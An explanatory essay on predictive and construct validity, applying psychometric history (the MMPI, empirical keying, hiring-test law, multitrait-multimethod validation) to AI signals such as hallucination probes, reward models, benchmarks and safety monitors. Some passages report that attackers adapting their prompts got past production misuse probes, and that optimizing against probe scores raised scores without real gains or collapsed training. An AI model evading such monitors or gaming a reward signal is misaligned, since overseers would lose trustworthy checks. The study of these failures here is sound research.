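# Predictive usefulness and construct validity in the signals used to train and evaluate AI

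## Signals, outcomes and the question of what a score measures

Predictive validity and construct validity are two standards for judging a test score. A score has predictive validity to the extent that it predicts some outcome, for whatever reason. It has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports reading it as a measure of a specific attribute, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. Psychologists developed both standards for tests of people, but they also matter for artificial intelligence, because developers use scores to train, select and monitor AI systems. Developers often have good evidence that a score correlates with good outcomes but little idea what it measures.

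One example is a score that tracks factual errors. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes make up names, dates or citations, which researchers call hallucinations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for them that needs little computation. The researchers asked models such as Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, for long and detailed answers. A second model with web search, Claude 4 Sonnet, looked up the names, dates and citations and labelled each one as supported or not. A small classifier then learned to predict the labels from the numbers that Llama computes internally as it writes. Given one fabricated and one genuine item at random, the classifier gives the fabricated one the higher score about 87 times in 100. Semantic entropy, a method that needs more computation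 because it draws several answers from the model and measures how much their meanings differ, does so about 71 times.

A developer could use this score to raise an alarm while a model writes, to choose between two models, or to reward a model in training for text that scores low. What the score measures is a separate question. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, have used similar scores as a training reward. In *Features as Rewards*, they interpret the scores as the model's "belief", meaning its uncertainty about a claim. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling a stored association, true or false. For example, if the training text often put Barack Obama next to Chicago, a model may write correctly that he studied there and wrongly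 that he was born there, through much the same internal process. *PARALLAX* (2026) raises the possibility that a detector can succeed on some popular test sets from wording alone, because of how those sets were assembled. Obeso and colleagues found that a classifier attached to one model also detects errors in text that other models wrote, so if the score is a belief, it can hardly be only a model's doubt about its own sentence.

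### Signals, criteria and constructs

A signal is any score used to train, select, monitor or evaluate an AI system. The criterion is the measurement of the outcome one cares about, and it can differ widely from the outcome itself. For hallucinations, the outcome of interest is truth, but the criterion is Claude's verdict after a web search. A classifier that predicted these verdicts perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. A human annotator who checked 50 verdicts agreed with 84% of them. In passages where the researchers had planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 729 of 904 and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items they had left unchanged. It also labelled items as fabricated when the search found too little evidence to decide.

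A proxy is a signal used in place of an outcome that is impractical or impossible to measure directly. The classifier's score becomes a proxy once a developer relies on it instead of the search.

Predictive validity concerns only how well a score forecasts a criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the newer idea of construct validity, gives the example of an employer who uses a block test because the score forecasts something about applicants' work. The employer has no interest in how well applicants handle blocks and doesn't need a theory of block-handling to use the score.

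A construct is an attribute that cannot be observed directly, such as anxiety, reasoning ability or honesty. Construct validity concerns whether a score supports a claim about a construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Researchers who use the test only to predict sweating need to report just the correlation and the conditions of the study. If they also claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other interpretations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should give a different result. Deciding between these interpretations requires convergent evidence that the score agrees with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence that it does not track measures of different constructs.

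### Correlation and AUROC

Two statistics carry most of the evidence about prediction. The correlation coefficient, $r$, describes how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1:

$$r=\frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2\;\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Suppose five workers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the block test and later make 12, 11, 14, 13 and 15 parts an hour. The average score is 3 and the average output is 13. Multiplying each worker's distance from the average score by their distance from the average output gives 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The squared distances add up to 10 for the test and 10 for the output, so the correlation is $r = 8/\sqrt{10 \times 10} = 0.8$. The top scorer also makes the most parts. The workers who scored 1 and 2 rank in the opposite order on output,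 as do those who scored 3 and 4, but an employer who hired by score would still do well.

AUROC suits a criterion with only two values, such as fabricated or genuine. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If three fabricated names score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four genuine names score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the fabricated name scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs. The exception is the pair with 0.4 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The 87 in 100 above is an AUROC of 0.87.

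AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not determine what threshold should trigger an alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in this example catches two of the three fabricated names and wrongly flags one of the four genuine ones. A high AUROC also does not show what produced the order. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that two scores can both reach an AUROC of 1 while only one of them changes with a nuisance, an attribute distinct from the target. Results also depend on the models and tests used. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared hallucination detectors across seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. In every model above 410 million parameters, a simple measure of the model's confidence in its own output beat the internal classifier, whereas the internal classifier did better on Llama-3.3-70B.

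### Reward models, benchmarks and probes

Developers train a reward model to predict human or expert judgments. Having people check every output would cost too much, so developers collect a limited number of comparisons, in which people say which of two answers they prefer, and train a language model to give the preferred answer a higher score. In a common version, the gap between the two scores determines the forecast. If one answer scores 2 and another 1, the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, converts the gap of 1 into 0.73, a forecast that 73 of 100 judges would prefer the first answer. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and each update makes the well-rewarded ones more likely, an answer's score serves as its reward. Prasad and colleagues describe the main weakness, which is that many different scoring rules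 fit the same limited set of judgments, and no one can tell from those judgments which rule the reward model has learned.

A benchmark, like a school exam, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and its score is usually the share of correct answers. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that scores 75% by solving 15 of 20 mathematical olympiad problems. One might conclude from this score that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, which is a forecast about another measurable outcome. The score is much weaker support for the conclusion that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, which is a claim about a construct.

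A linear probe is the kind of classifier in the hallucination case. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it computes a long list of numbers for every token, the activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through the logistic function:

$$p=\sigma(w^\top h+b)$$

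Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ the constant and $\sigma$ the logistic function. If the activations are 3 and 1, the weights 1 and −1, and the constant −1, the sum is 1 and the score is 0.73. Real lists have thousands of entries, and training adjusts the weights until the scores match labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues score every token and use the highest score within a name or date as the score for the whole item. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high accuracy establishes that the property can be decoded from the activations, which is a correlational finding.

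### Five uses of a signal

Testing specialists define validity relative to how a score is used. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of scores for a given use, and requires separate evidence for each interpretation. In *Construct Validity*, a lecture on measurement with AI, the economists Dell and Rambachan (2026) call construct validity "use-contingent" because a measure that works as a passive description may stop working once decisions depend on it and people adjust their behavior in response.

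Scores for AI systems have five uses that should be distinguished. The uses differ in what the developer claims by relying on the score, and in optimization pressure, meaning how strongly selection or training pushes outputs or models toward high scores.

| Use | What the developer does | Optimization pressure | What the developer asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold | Low, unless the people under watch adapt | Scores past the threshold go with the bad outcome on the inputs the system actually receives |
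| Ranking or selecting | Keeps the best-scoring output or model | Grows with the number of candidates | The order is right, above all near the top |
| Filtering training data | Drops examples that score badly | One round of selection, with lasting effects on the next model | The remaining data are better and have not become skewed in some other way |
| Training reward | Updates the model toward high-scoring outputs, over and over | Highest | Score and outcome will still rise together after the model has changed |
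| Public claim | Publishes the score as evidence of an attribute | None from the claim itself; more once buyers or regulators act on it | The score measures the named construct |

A monitor can face strong pressure even when nobody trains the model against it. Google DeepMind already uses probes to monitor the public versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that score incoming requests for signs of cyberattack, so that the system can intervene before answering if the score passes a threshold. The team found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, even without an adversary. New designs helped with long prompts, but the team's techniques made no significant difference against attackers who kept adapting their prompts to get through.

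Selection can also fail less visibly, by raising scores without improving outcomes. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested features from inside a robot-control model as a feedback signal. The features were associated with success in a small pilot. Choosing among candidate actions by the signal produced much higher scores than choosing at random, but the robot did not succeed more often.

When a score is used to filter training data, anything that affects the score, including things it isn't meant to measure, affects which examples remain. Suppose a developer runs a hallucination probe over model-written training examples and removes the ones it flags. If Cheang and colleagues are right about recall, the filter will tend to keep false statements that rest on strong associations. In their data, those statements mostly concern well-known subjects. A model trained on the filtered examples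 would learn from them.

Training reward is the most demanding use of a signal, because the model being scored changes in response to the score. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a linear probe could identify its correct solutions almost without error. When they added the same probe to the reward, performance collapsed, so the probe's accuracy did not guarantee that it was safe to use as a reward. Training on probe scores does not always cause collapse, since Prasad and colleagues report that it reduced hallucinations.

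Public claims assert a great deal, though they put little pressure on the signal at first. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes how researchers who once offered a dataset for evaluating accuracy on a task now offer measures of "intelligence" and "general reasoning". Law can raise the stakes further. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models in the higher class have many more obligations.

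### Whether prediction is enough

One answer is that a signal is good enough if it predicts the outcome. Anyone can check a forecast against a criterion, whereas theories of what a score "really" measures are hard to test and often wrong. An employer who waited for a theory of block-handling would miss good hires for no benefit. The psychologist Anne Anastasi at one point called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures something beyond its criterion. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its probe work, takes a somewhat similar view. It offers several guesses at why training on probe scores should work, and adds that the empirical success "speaks for itself".

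The opposing view is that developers must understand a signal before they rely on it. Klein, for example, asks that concept measurements be "validated, not just decoded". A correlation measured under one set of conditions may not hold when developers use the signal on new kinds of input or on a model that has since changed. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about counselors, who must predict behavior in situations where no one has computed an anxiety test's correlation, and so rely on what they know about anxiety in general. In AI, Cheang and colleagues tested several detection methods on a Llama model. The methods reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that did not involve a strong association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that did, such as those based on the link between Obama and Chicago. The lowest of these scores is no better than guessing, and a single average over both kinds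 of error would have hidden the difference.

Someone who thinks prediction suffices can accept those numbers, which are themselves predictive findings. A developer who tests a detector on enough kinds of error will find its weak spot with or without a theory. But Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much each depended on the name in the question because they already had a hypothesis about what the activations encode. It is hard to say how many kinds of error a developer without that hypothesis would have tried before finding the weak spot.

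## Predictive validity and the case for using test items nobody can explain

A developer may want to use a signal without knowing what it measures. Psychologists argued over the same choice with test scores long before AI. Paul Meehl made the classic defense of using such scores in 1945, ten years before he and Cronbach set out construct validity. His paper *The Dynamics of "Structured" Personality Tests* defended a psychiatric questionnaire that contained items its own makers could not explain.

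The questionnaire was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI, which the psychologist Starke Hathaway and the psychiatrist J. Charnley McKinley had published two years earlier. Test takers mark some 550 short statements true or false, and their answers count toward several scales, most of them named after a psychiatric diagnosis of the time. Answering "false" to "I sometimes tease animals" adds a point to the depression scale. Nobody knew why depressed patients denied teasing animals more often than other people did. Meehl called the relation "theoretically mysterious", in a passage reprinted in *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (Lilienfeld and Waller, 2005), but he saw no reason to drop the item.

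### Meehl's argument

Meehl argued that a questionnaire can work even if people know themselves poorly and read the questions differently. He was answering psychologists who preferred inkblots and other open-ended tests, and who objected that either problem would stop a questionnaire from working.

His first premise is that an answer is a piece of behavior. When a patient marks "true" beside a statement about having many headaches, the tester learns that the patient reports having many headaches. The patient may have fewer than average, but that answer may still correlate with other behavior.

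The second premise is that researchers can find out by experiment what a given answer goes along with. Meehl illustrated this with the statement "My parents and family find more fault with me than they should". Patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality marked it true more often than people in general. Meehl supposed that the parents of such patients had plenty to complain about, so the answer was probably wrong as a report, but it still helped to identify the patients.

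The third premise is that psychologists cannot work out these relations by reasoning alone. Someone who writes items to fit a theory has to predict "beforehand what certain sorts of people will say about themselves". Meehl thought that no one knew enough to do this, and he tentatively suggested that earlier questionnaires had performed poorly because their designers had tried. He concluded that psychologists may use an item once the data establish its relation to the diagnosis, and that "the wherefore of it may be left aside for the moment".

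The first two premises are hard to dispute. Most of the later argument concerned the third, which is a claim about the state of psychology in 1945. The conclusion is narrower than it may look, because the criterion for the depression scale was a psychiatrist's diagnosis. The evidence therefore supported using the item to forecast diagnoses in people like those already tested, but not the claim that it measures sadness. Meehl did not think explanations were worthless. According to Lilienfeld and Waller, he suspected that many MMPI items worked because they picked up perceptions of oneself and the world that people often do not put into words.

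Meehl could point to an older test built on the same principle, the Strong Vocational Interest Blank, which the psychologist Edward Strong published in 1927. It asks people whether they like, dislike or feel indifferent to a long list of occupations, school subjects and amusements. Strong compared the answers of men in one occupation, such as engineers, with those of men in general, and gave points for the answers on which the two groups differed. A student gets a high engineer score by sharing engineers' likes and dislikes, including ones with no obvious connection to engineering.

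### How empirical keying works

In this method, which psychologists call empirical keying, the test builder chooses items only because they separate known groups, regardless of their content. The builder starts with a large pool of items. Hathaway and McKinley gathered about a thousand statements from textbooks, case notes and older questionnaires, then cut them to about half.

Next come the criterion groups. For the depression scale, the main group consisted of 50 patients whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with depression. The comparison group consisted largely of people visiting friends and relatives at the university's hospitals. Everyone answers every item, and the builder compares the groups one item at a time. To take invented numbers, suppose that 35 of 50 patients (70%) answer "false" to the statement about animals, against 100 of 200 visitors (50%). The standard error, which is the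 typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce in groups this large, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{50}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx0.074$$

The observed difference of 0.20 is 2.7 standard errors. Chance produces a difference of more than about two standard errors only one time in twenty, so the builder keeps the item and gives a point for answering "false". A person's score is the total number of points.

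Hathaway and McKinley found that some patients who were not depressed also scored high on the early version of their scale, so they added items that separated these patients from the depressed ones. The choice of comparison group determines what a keyed scale can distinguish. If the builder compares patients only with healthy visitors, any item that reflects being ill or unhappy in general will pass.

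The last step is cross-validation. The builder gives the finished scale to people whose answers were not used to choose the items, and checks whether it still separates the groups.

The linear probes described earlier work in much the same way, with activations in place of questionnaire items. No one has to explain why activation 2,117 should get a negative weight. A test on held-out examples replaces cross-validation.

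### What a modest correlation is worth

Scores that forecast human behavior rarely correlate strongly with it. A score that has a correlation of 0.30 with performance accounts for only 9% of the variation in it (0.30 squared), but can still be very useful to someone choosing among many candidates.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, that half of them would succeed if hired, and that the test correlates 0.30 with later performance. Picking at random would give 50 successes. Now suppose the employer takes the 100 top scorers. If scores and performance both follow the bell curve, an applicant whose score lies $x$ standard deviations above average (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) succeeds with probability

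$$P(\text{success}\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,x}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve lying below a point. The top tenth of applicants score about 1.75 standard deviations above average. Putting 1.75 and 0.30 into the formula gives $\Phi(0.55)$, or 0.71. The employer gets about 71 successes instead of 50, without knowing anything about why the test works. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables of such figures for employers in 1939.

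The benefit depends as much on how many applicants the employer must hire, and how many could do the job anyway, as on the test. An employer who has to hire the better-scoring half of the applicants gets only about 60 successes per 100 hires. If 90% of applicants could do the job anyway, hiring the top-scoring tenth raises the success rate from 90% to about 97%.

The same arithmetic looks worse from the applicants' side. In the first example, 500 of the 1,000 applicants would have succeeded, and the employer hired 71 of them. The other 429 were among the 900 it rejected, so nearly half of the rejected applicants would have succeeded.

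### Three ways to misjudge a test

Shrinkage is the drop in a test's apparent validity when researchers try it on new people. If a builder screens 500 items that have nothing to do with depression, about 25 will pass a one-in-twenty significance test by luck. A scale made from those 25 will separate the groups used to choose them quite well but be useless on anyone else. Edward Cureton demonstrated this with a joke experiment in 1950. For each of 29 students, he shook up 85 numbered tags, threw them on a table, and treated the side each tag landed on as the student's answer to an item. He then kept the items that went with good grades. The resulting test correlated 0.82 with the same students' grades.

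A similar thing happens when a builder keeps all the items but calculates the best weight for each. A standard correction estimates how much of the result is luck:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}}=1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$$

$R$ is the correlation in the original sample, $n$ the number of people and $k$ the number of items. With 20 items and a correlation of 0.50, the corrected figure is about 0.25 for 100 people and 0.49 for 2,000. The correction estimates how well ideal weights would do. Weights from a small sample usually do worse, so cross-validation is the better check.

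Range restriction makes a test look worse than it is. The employer in the example might check the test a year later by comparing scores with performance among the 100 people hired. These people all scored high, and their scores vary only 0.41 times as much as those of all applicants. The expected correlation among them is

$$r_{\text{hired}}=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}=\frac{0.30\times0.41}{\sqrt{0.91+0.09\times0.17}}\approx0.13$$

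where $u$ is that ratio. The employer might well throw out a test that had saved 21 bad hires. A developer who checks a reward model only on the answers it ranked highest can make the same mistake.

Criterion contamination occurs when test scores influence the outcome used to validate the test. For example, supervisors who have seen the scores may rate high scorers more kindly. Suppose a test is unrelated to performance, but each supervisor's rating equals the worker's true performance plus half the worker's test score, with both on the same scale. The test will then correlate 0.45 with the ratings. Cross-validation does not remove this correlation, because the new workers' supervisors will have seen the scores too.

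### How the method fared

In 1945 Meehl conceded that people could answer a questionnaire defensively more easily than they could a set of inkblots, although even a psychologist could not guess which scale many of the items belonged to. Defensive answering is an early case of people optimizing against a signal. His remedy, developed in his doctoral dissertation and published with Hathaway in 1946, was another empirically keyed scale, called K. It consists mainly of items that separated psychiatric patients with normal-looking results from people who were well. A high K score adds points to five of the clinical scales to make up for what a defensive patient has held back. Later studies gave this correction little support, and the test's newer versions omit it.

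In 1971 the psychologist Douglas Jackson attacked the third premise in a paper that borrowed Meehl's title. Jackson argued that a test builder should begin by defining the trait, write items to fit the definition, and make sure from the start that the scale does not also measure other traits or a general habit of giving agreeable answers. He also predicted that untrained people could, in a few hours, write scales as good as those produced by empirical keying.

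Ashton and Goldberg took up the challenge in 1973. They had psychology students and people with no training in psychology write scales for sociability, achievement and dominance, then compared respondents' scores with ratings by their peers. On average, the untrained writers' scales predicted the ratings about as well as the matching scales of the California Psychological Inventory, a well-known questionnaire built largely by empirical keying. Scales from Jackson's own questionnaire predicted them best.

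Hase and Goldberg (1967) had earlier compared the methods more evenly. From a single pool of items, they built 11 scales by each of four methods: empirical keying, factor analysis (which groups items that people tend to answer alike), and two versions of choosing items by judgment or theory. They tested the scales on 200 female students against 13 criteria, and after cross-validation the four methods predicted about equally well. Matthias Burisch reviewed the comparisons available by 1984 and found that no method was consistently more valid. He recommended writing items to fit a definition, because such scales take less work to build and their scores are easier to explain.

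These results refute the strong form of Meehl's third premise, since psychologists, and even amateurs, can often guess which answers will go with a trait. They remove the main reason for using items nobody can explain, at least for traits like dominance that everyone knows from daily life, though they don't show that keying fails. It is less clear how far this applies to a language model's activations, because no one has everyday experience of those and no amateur could write down a good set of weights in an afternoon.

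The unexplained items did badly when tested. In the 1940s Daniel Wiener sorted the items of several MMPI scales into "obvious" ones, which plainly concern symptoms, and "subtle" ones, such as the statement about animals. If Meehl was right, the subtle items should have been especially valuable, because people who want to fake can't tell how to answer them. Gynther, Burkhart and Hovanitz tested this in 1979 by comparing students' scores on the psychopathic personality scale with their reports of nonconforming behavior, and found that the obvious items predicted those reports better. Burkhart, Christian and Gynther had found in 1978 that when people tried to look disturbed, their scores rose on the obvious items and fell on the subtle ones. On many subtle items, the answer that earns the point sounds healthy or respectable, such as denying that one teases animals, so someone faking illness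 gives the other answer. Weed, Ben-Porath and Butcher concluded in 1990 that the subtle scales failed both as descriptions of personality and as a check on faking.

Chance is one likely reason for this. With hundreds of candidate items and only 50 patients in the main group, some items would have passed by luck, and an item with no visible connection to depression is more likely to be one of them than an item about crying. A psychologist who distrusts a strange item in effect uses prior knowledge to guard against shrinkage. This is useful when the sample is small, but less so when there are thousands of new cases to test the item on.

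Meehl changed his mind too, largely persuaded by Jackson. In 1972 he wrote that a good item should make theoretical sense to an expert, at least after the fact. Lilienfeld and Waller report that he now judged his earlier position "half-right". He still held that psychologists should ultimately use data to judge whether an item works, but no longer thought they should choose items with almost no reference to theory.

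The MMPI's later history followed the same course. Most of its scales consisted of items that patients and healthy people had answered differently, so many scales shared a large component of general unhappiness, and some shared items as well. A patient who scored high on one therefore tended to score high on several, which made the scales poor at telling one disorder from another. In 2003 Auke Tellegen and colleagues published a restructured set. They isolated the shared component, which they called demoralization, and gave it its own scale. Then they identified what was distinctive in each old scale, built a shorter scale around it, and added items from the rest of the questionnaire that correlated with this core and not with the others. The new scales overlapped less and generally predicted the relevant symptoms at least as well as the old ones. They became the center of a 338-item version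 in 2008 and, in revised form, of the MMPI-3 in 2020. Critics included David Nichols, who argued in 2006 that depression is a mixture of symptoms and that the purer scale left some of them out.

### The return of the single item

Recent research has partly revived Meehl's position. Personality psychologists usually add up questionnaire answers into scores for the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Seeboth and Mõttus (2018) tested whether this loses information. They tried to predict 40 outcomes for 8,719 members of a British study that has followed people born in one week of 1958, using either the five trait scores or the 50 individual items. They fitted the prediction rules on one part of the sample and tested them on another. The items predicted most outcomes better, by roughly 30% on average.

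René Mõttus and colleagues call the narrow characteristics behind single items "nuances". In one paper they argue that psychologists should treat prediction and explanation as separate goals, each with its own methods. A researcher who wants to forecast an outcome should use whatever items forecast it. Broad traits may still be better for someone who wants a theory or a description that people can remember.

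This supports the half of Meehl's position that he never gave up. It gives less support to the other half, because psychologists wrote each of the 50 items to measure one of the five traits, and each item has a plain meaning. The study also had many more people per item than Hathaway and McKinley had, and it used statistical methods that reduce the weights of items with weak evidence. When a single item predicts an outcome better than the trait does, a researcher can read the item and guess why, but a single activation usually has no content that a researcher can read in this way.

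### Prediction as a legal defense

Since the 1970s, American employment law has treated a hiring test's ability to predict job performance as a sufficient defense of the test. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements kept out more black applicants than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that such requirements could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, a rule lawyers call disparate-impact liability.

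Four federal agencies then agreed on what counts as good evidence for a test. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The agencies' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) apply when a test has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group. As a rule of thumb, this means the group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50% of men and 30% of women pass, the ratio is 0.6, and the employer generally has to justify the test.

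One way to do so is a criterion study, which shows that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance. Ordinarily the relationship must be strong enough that chance would produce it no more than one time in twenty. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, and their standards for a criterion study don't require an employer to explain why an item works. An employer can instead show that the test is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist, but this option isn't available for tests of traits such as intelligence or personality. The third option is a construct study, which must show that the test measures a characteristic important for the job.

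The employer need not understand the test, but the EEOC text does require a review of the job, so that the criterion represents work that matters. Employers can use production rate, error rate or absenteeism without a full job analysis if they show that these measures are important. They must keep test scores out of the judgments that serve as the criterion. They should also use a large sample or cross-validation to guard against results inflated by trying many tests or fitting weights to one sample. The text also warns that a severely restricted range of scores can produce misleading evidence of unfairness to a group.

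The evidence must also match how the employer uses the test. A study that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants by score if ranking has the greater adverse impact. If two tests are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. If members of one group do better on the job than their scores predict, the employer has to revise the test, replace it, or change how it uses it.

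On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, that calls these rules unlawful. It objects that they push employers toward decisions based on race and that their demands are excessive, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion study and 25 for a construct study. Under its reading of the law, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. This is a lower standard than predictive validity, since a test could seem reasonable and still predict nothing.

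The opinion did not itself repeal the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive rules in November 2026, effective January 2027, and to deal with the record-keeping rules separately. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. Until a final rule takes effect, the Guidelines remain in place for private employers. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed them from the rules for federal hiring but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. That change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

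The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the main professional body for psychologists who design hiring tests, strongly opposes rescission. It argues that employers would face more legal challenges and be less certain of how to defend themselves. Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, so an employer may have to prove that a test is related to the job without official guidance on how to prove it. The National Law Review notes that courts may keep using the old validation principles even after the agency withdraws them.

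Employers increasingly use AI to screen applicants, so the old question about unexplained items is practical again. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. She judges any screening device by whether it "actually measure[s] what the job requires". The 1978 rules are more permissive than this wording suggests, because an employer with a sound criterion study could defend a screen that no one understands. But the study would have to cover the screen in the form the employer uses and for the same purpose, and a vendor's accuracy figure from other jobs and applicants might not do that.

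## Construct validity and three accounts of what a score measures

An employer who defends a hiring test with a criterion study has to show that its scores predict job performance, but does not have to establish what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this in 1955, ten years after Meehl defended the use of unexplained items. They introduced construct validity for tests whose users interpret the score as a measure of something, such as "anxiety" or "creativity", that no available outcome fully captures.

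### From a correlation to a claim about anxiety

Their imaginary test, X, correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after a failed psychology exam. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because anxious people should also differ from calm people in situations unrelated to psychology exams.

Cronbach and Meehl then supply the missing evidence with hypothetical results. X correlates 0.45 with how tense a student seems to his fraternity brothers in daily life. It correlates 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks, a threat unrelated to grades, disrupt a student's thinking, and 0.68 with the Taylor scale, an existing anxiety questionnaire. Average X scores are highest among patients with an anxiety diagnosis, followed by patients with reactive depression, people with no diagnosis, and patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Sweating under threat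 of failure in psychology also correlates 0.60 with sweating under threat of failure in mathematics, so the response isn't specific to one course.

Most of these results fit anxiety, but some would fit academic ambition nearly as well, since an ambitious student might also look tense and dread failing mathematics. The strongest evidence against ambition is that X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, all of which should correlate with ambition. Cronbach and Meehl consider it "fairly safe" to reject that reading. Other explanations are harder to rule out. For example, general unhappiness, which later turned out to be reflected in most of the MMPI's scales, could also make students seem tense and raise the scores of depressed patients.

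The two psychologists doubted that one number could express how well a test measures a construct, but they showed how to set rough limits. Suppose that creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that demands some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that does reflect creativity is 36%. That share would then lie between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the puzzle might overlap in something other than creativity.

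Experiments can supply evidence that correlations cannot. If coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test and also improves their schoolwork, the higher scores are still informative about intellectual functioning. If coaching raises only the scores, the test partly measures skill at taking tests.

### Agreement across methods

Test X's correlation of 0.68 with the Taylor scale, apparently the best evidence for the test, may be misleading. If X is also a questionnaire, the two sets of scores could correlate because some people readily mark "true" or describe themselves in gloomy terms. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to detect this. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and reasoned that researchers can separate the two only by measuring at least two traits, each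 by at least two methods.

One of their examples uses data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Classmates judged each child's character, and the children also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. These are the correlations for two of the traits:

| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
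| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which describe how closely a measure agrees with itself when researchers repeat it or compare its two halves. Convergent evidence for honesty would be a high correlation between the classmates' judgments of honesty and the word test's honesty scores, but that correlation is 0.12. Discriminant evidence would be a lower correlation between honesty and courtesy, but the classmates' judgments of honesty correlate 0.14 with the word test's courtesy scores and 0.74 with the classmates' judgments of courtesy. The correlations depend far more on the method than on the trait.

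The word test is unreliable, and noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate. Even if both honesty measures reflected exactly the same trait, the highest correlation to expect between them would be

$$\sqrt{0.80\times0.38}\approx0.55$$

Dividing 0.12 by 0.55 gives an estimated correlation of 0.22 without noise, so unreliability explains only part of the failure. The same correction raises the 0.74 correlation between the classmates' judgments of honesty and courtesy to about 0.91, which suggests that the classmates hardly distinguished the two. A researcher with only these judgments would have seen a reliable measure of honesty and apparent evidence that polite children are honest.

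Campbell and Fiske asked for four things. Two measures of one trait, taken by different methods, should correlate well above zero. They should correlate more with each other than either does with a different trait measured by the other method, and preferably more than different traits measured by the same method do. The traits should also relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used. Campbell and Fiske thought that in research on individual differences, measures of the same trait by different methods typically failed to correlate more than measures of different traits by the same method.

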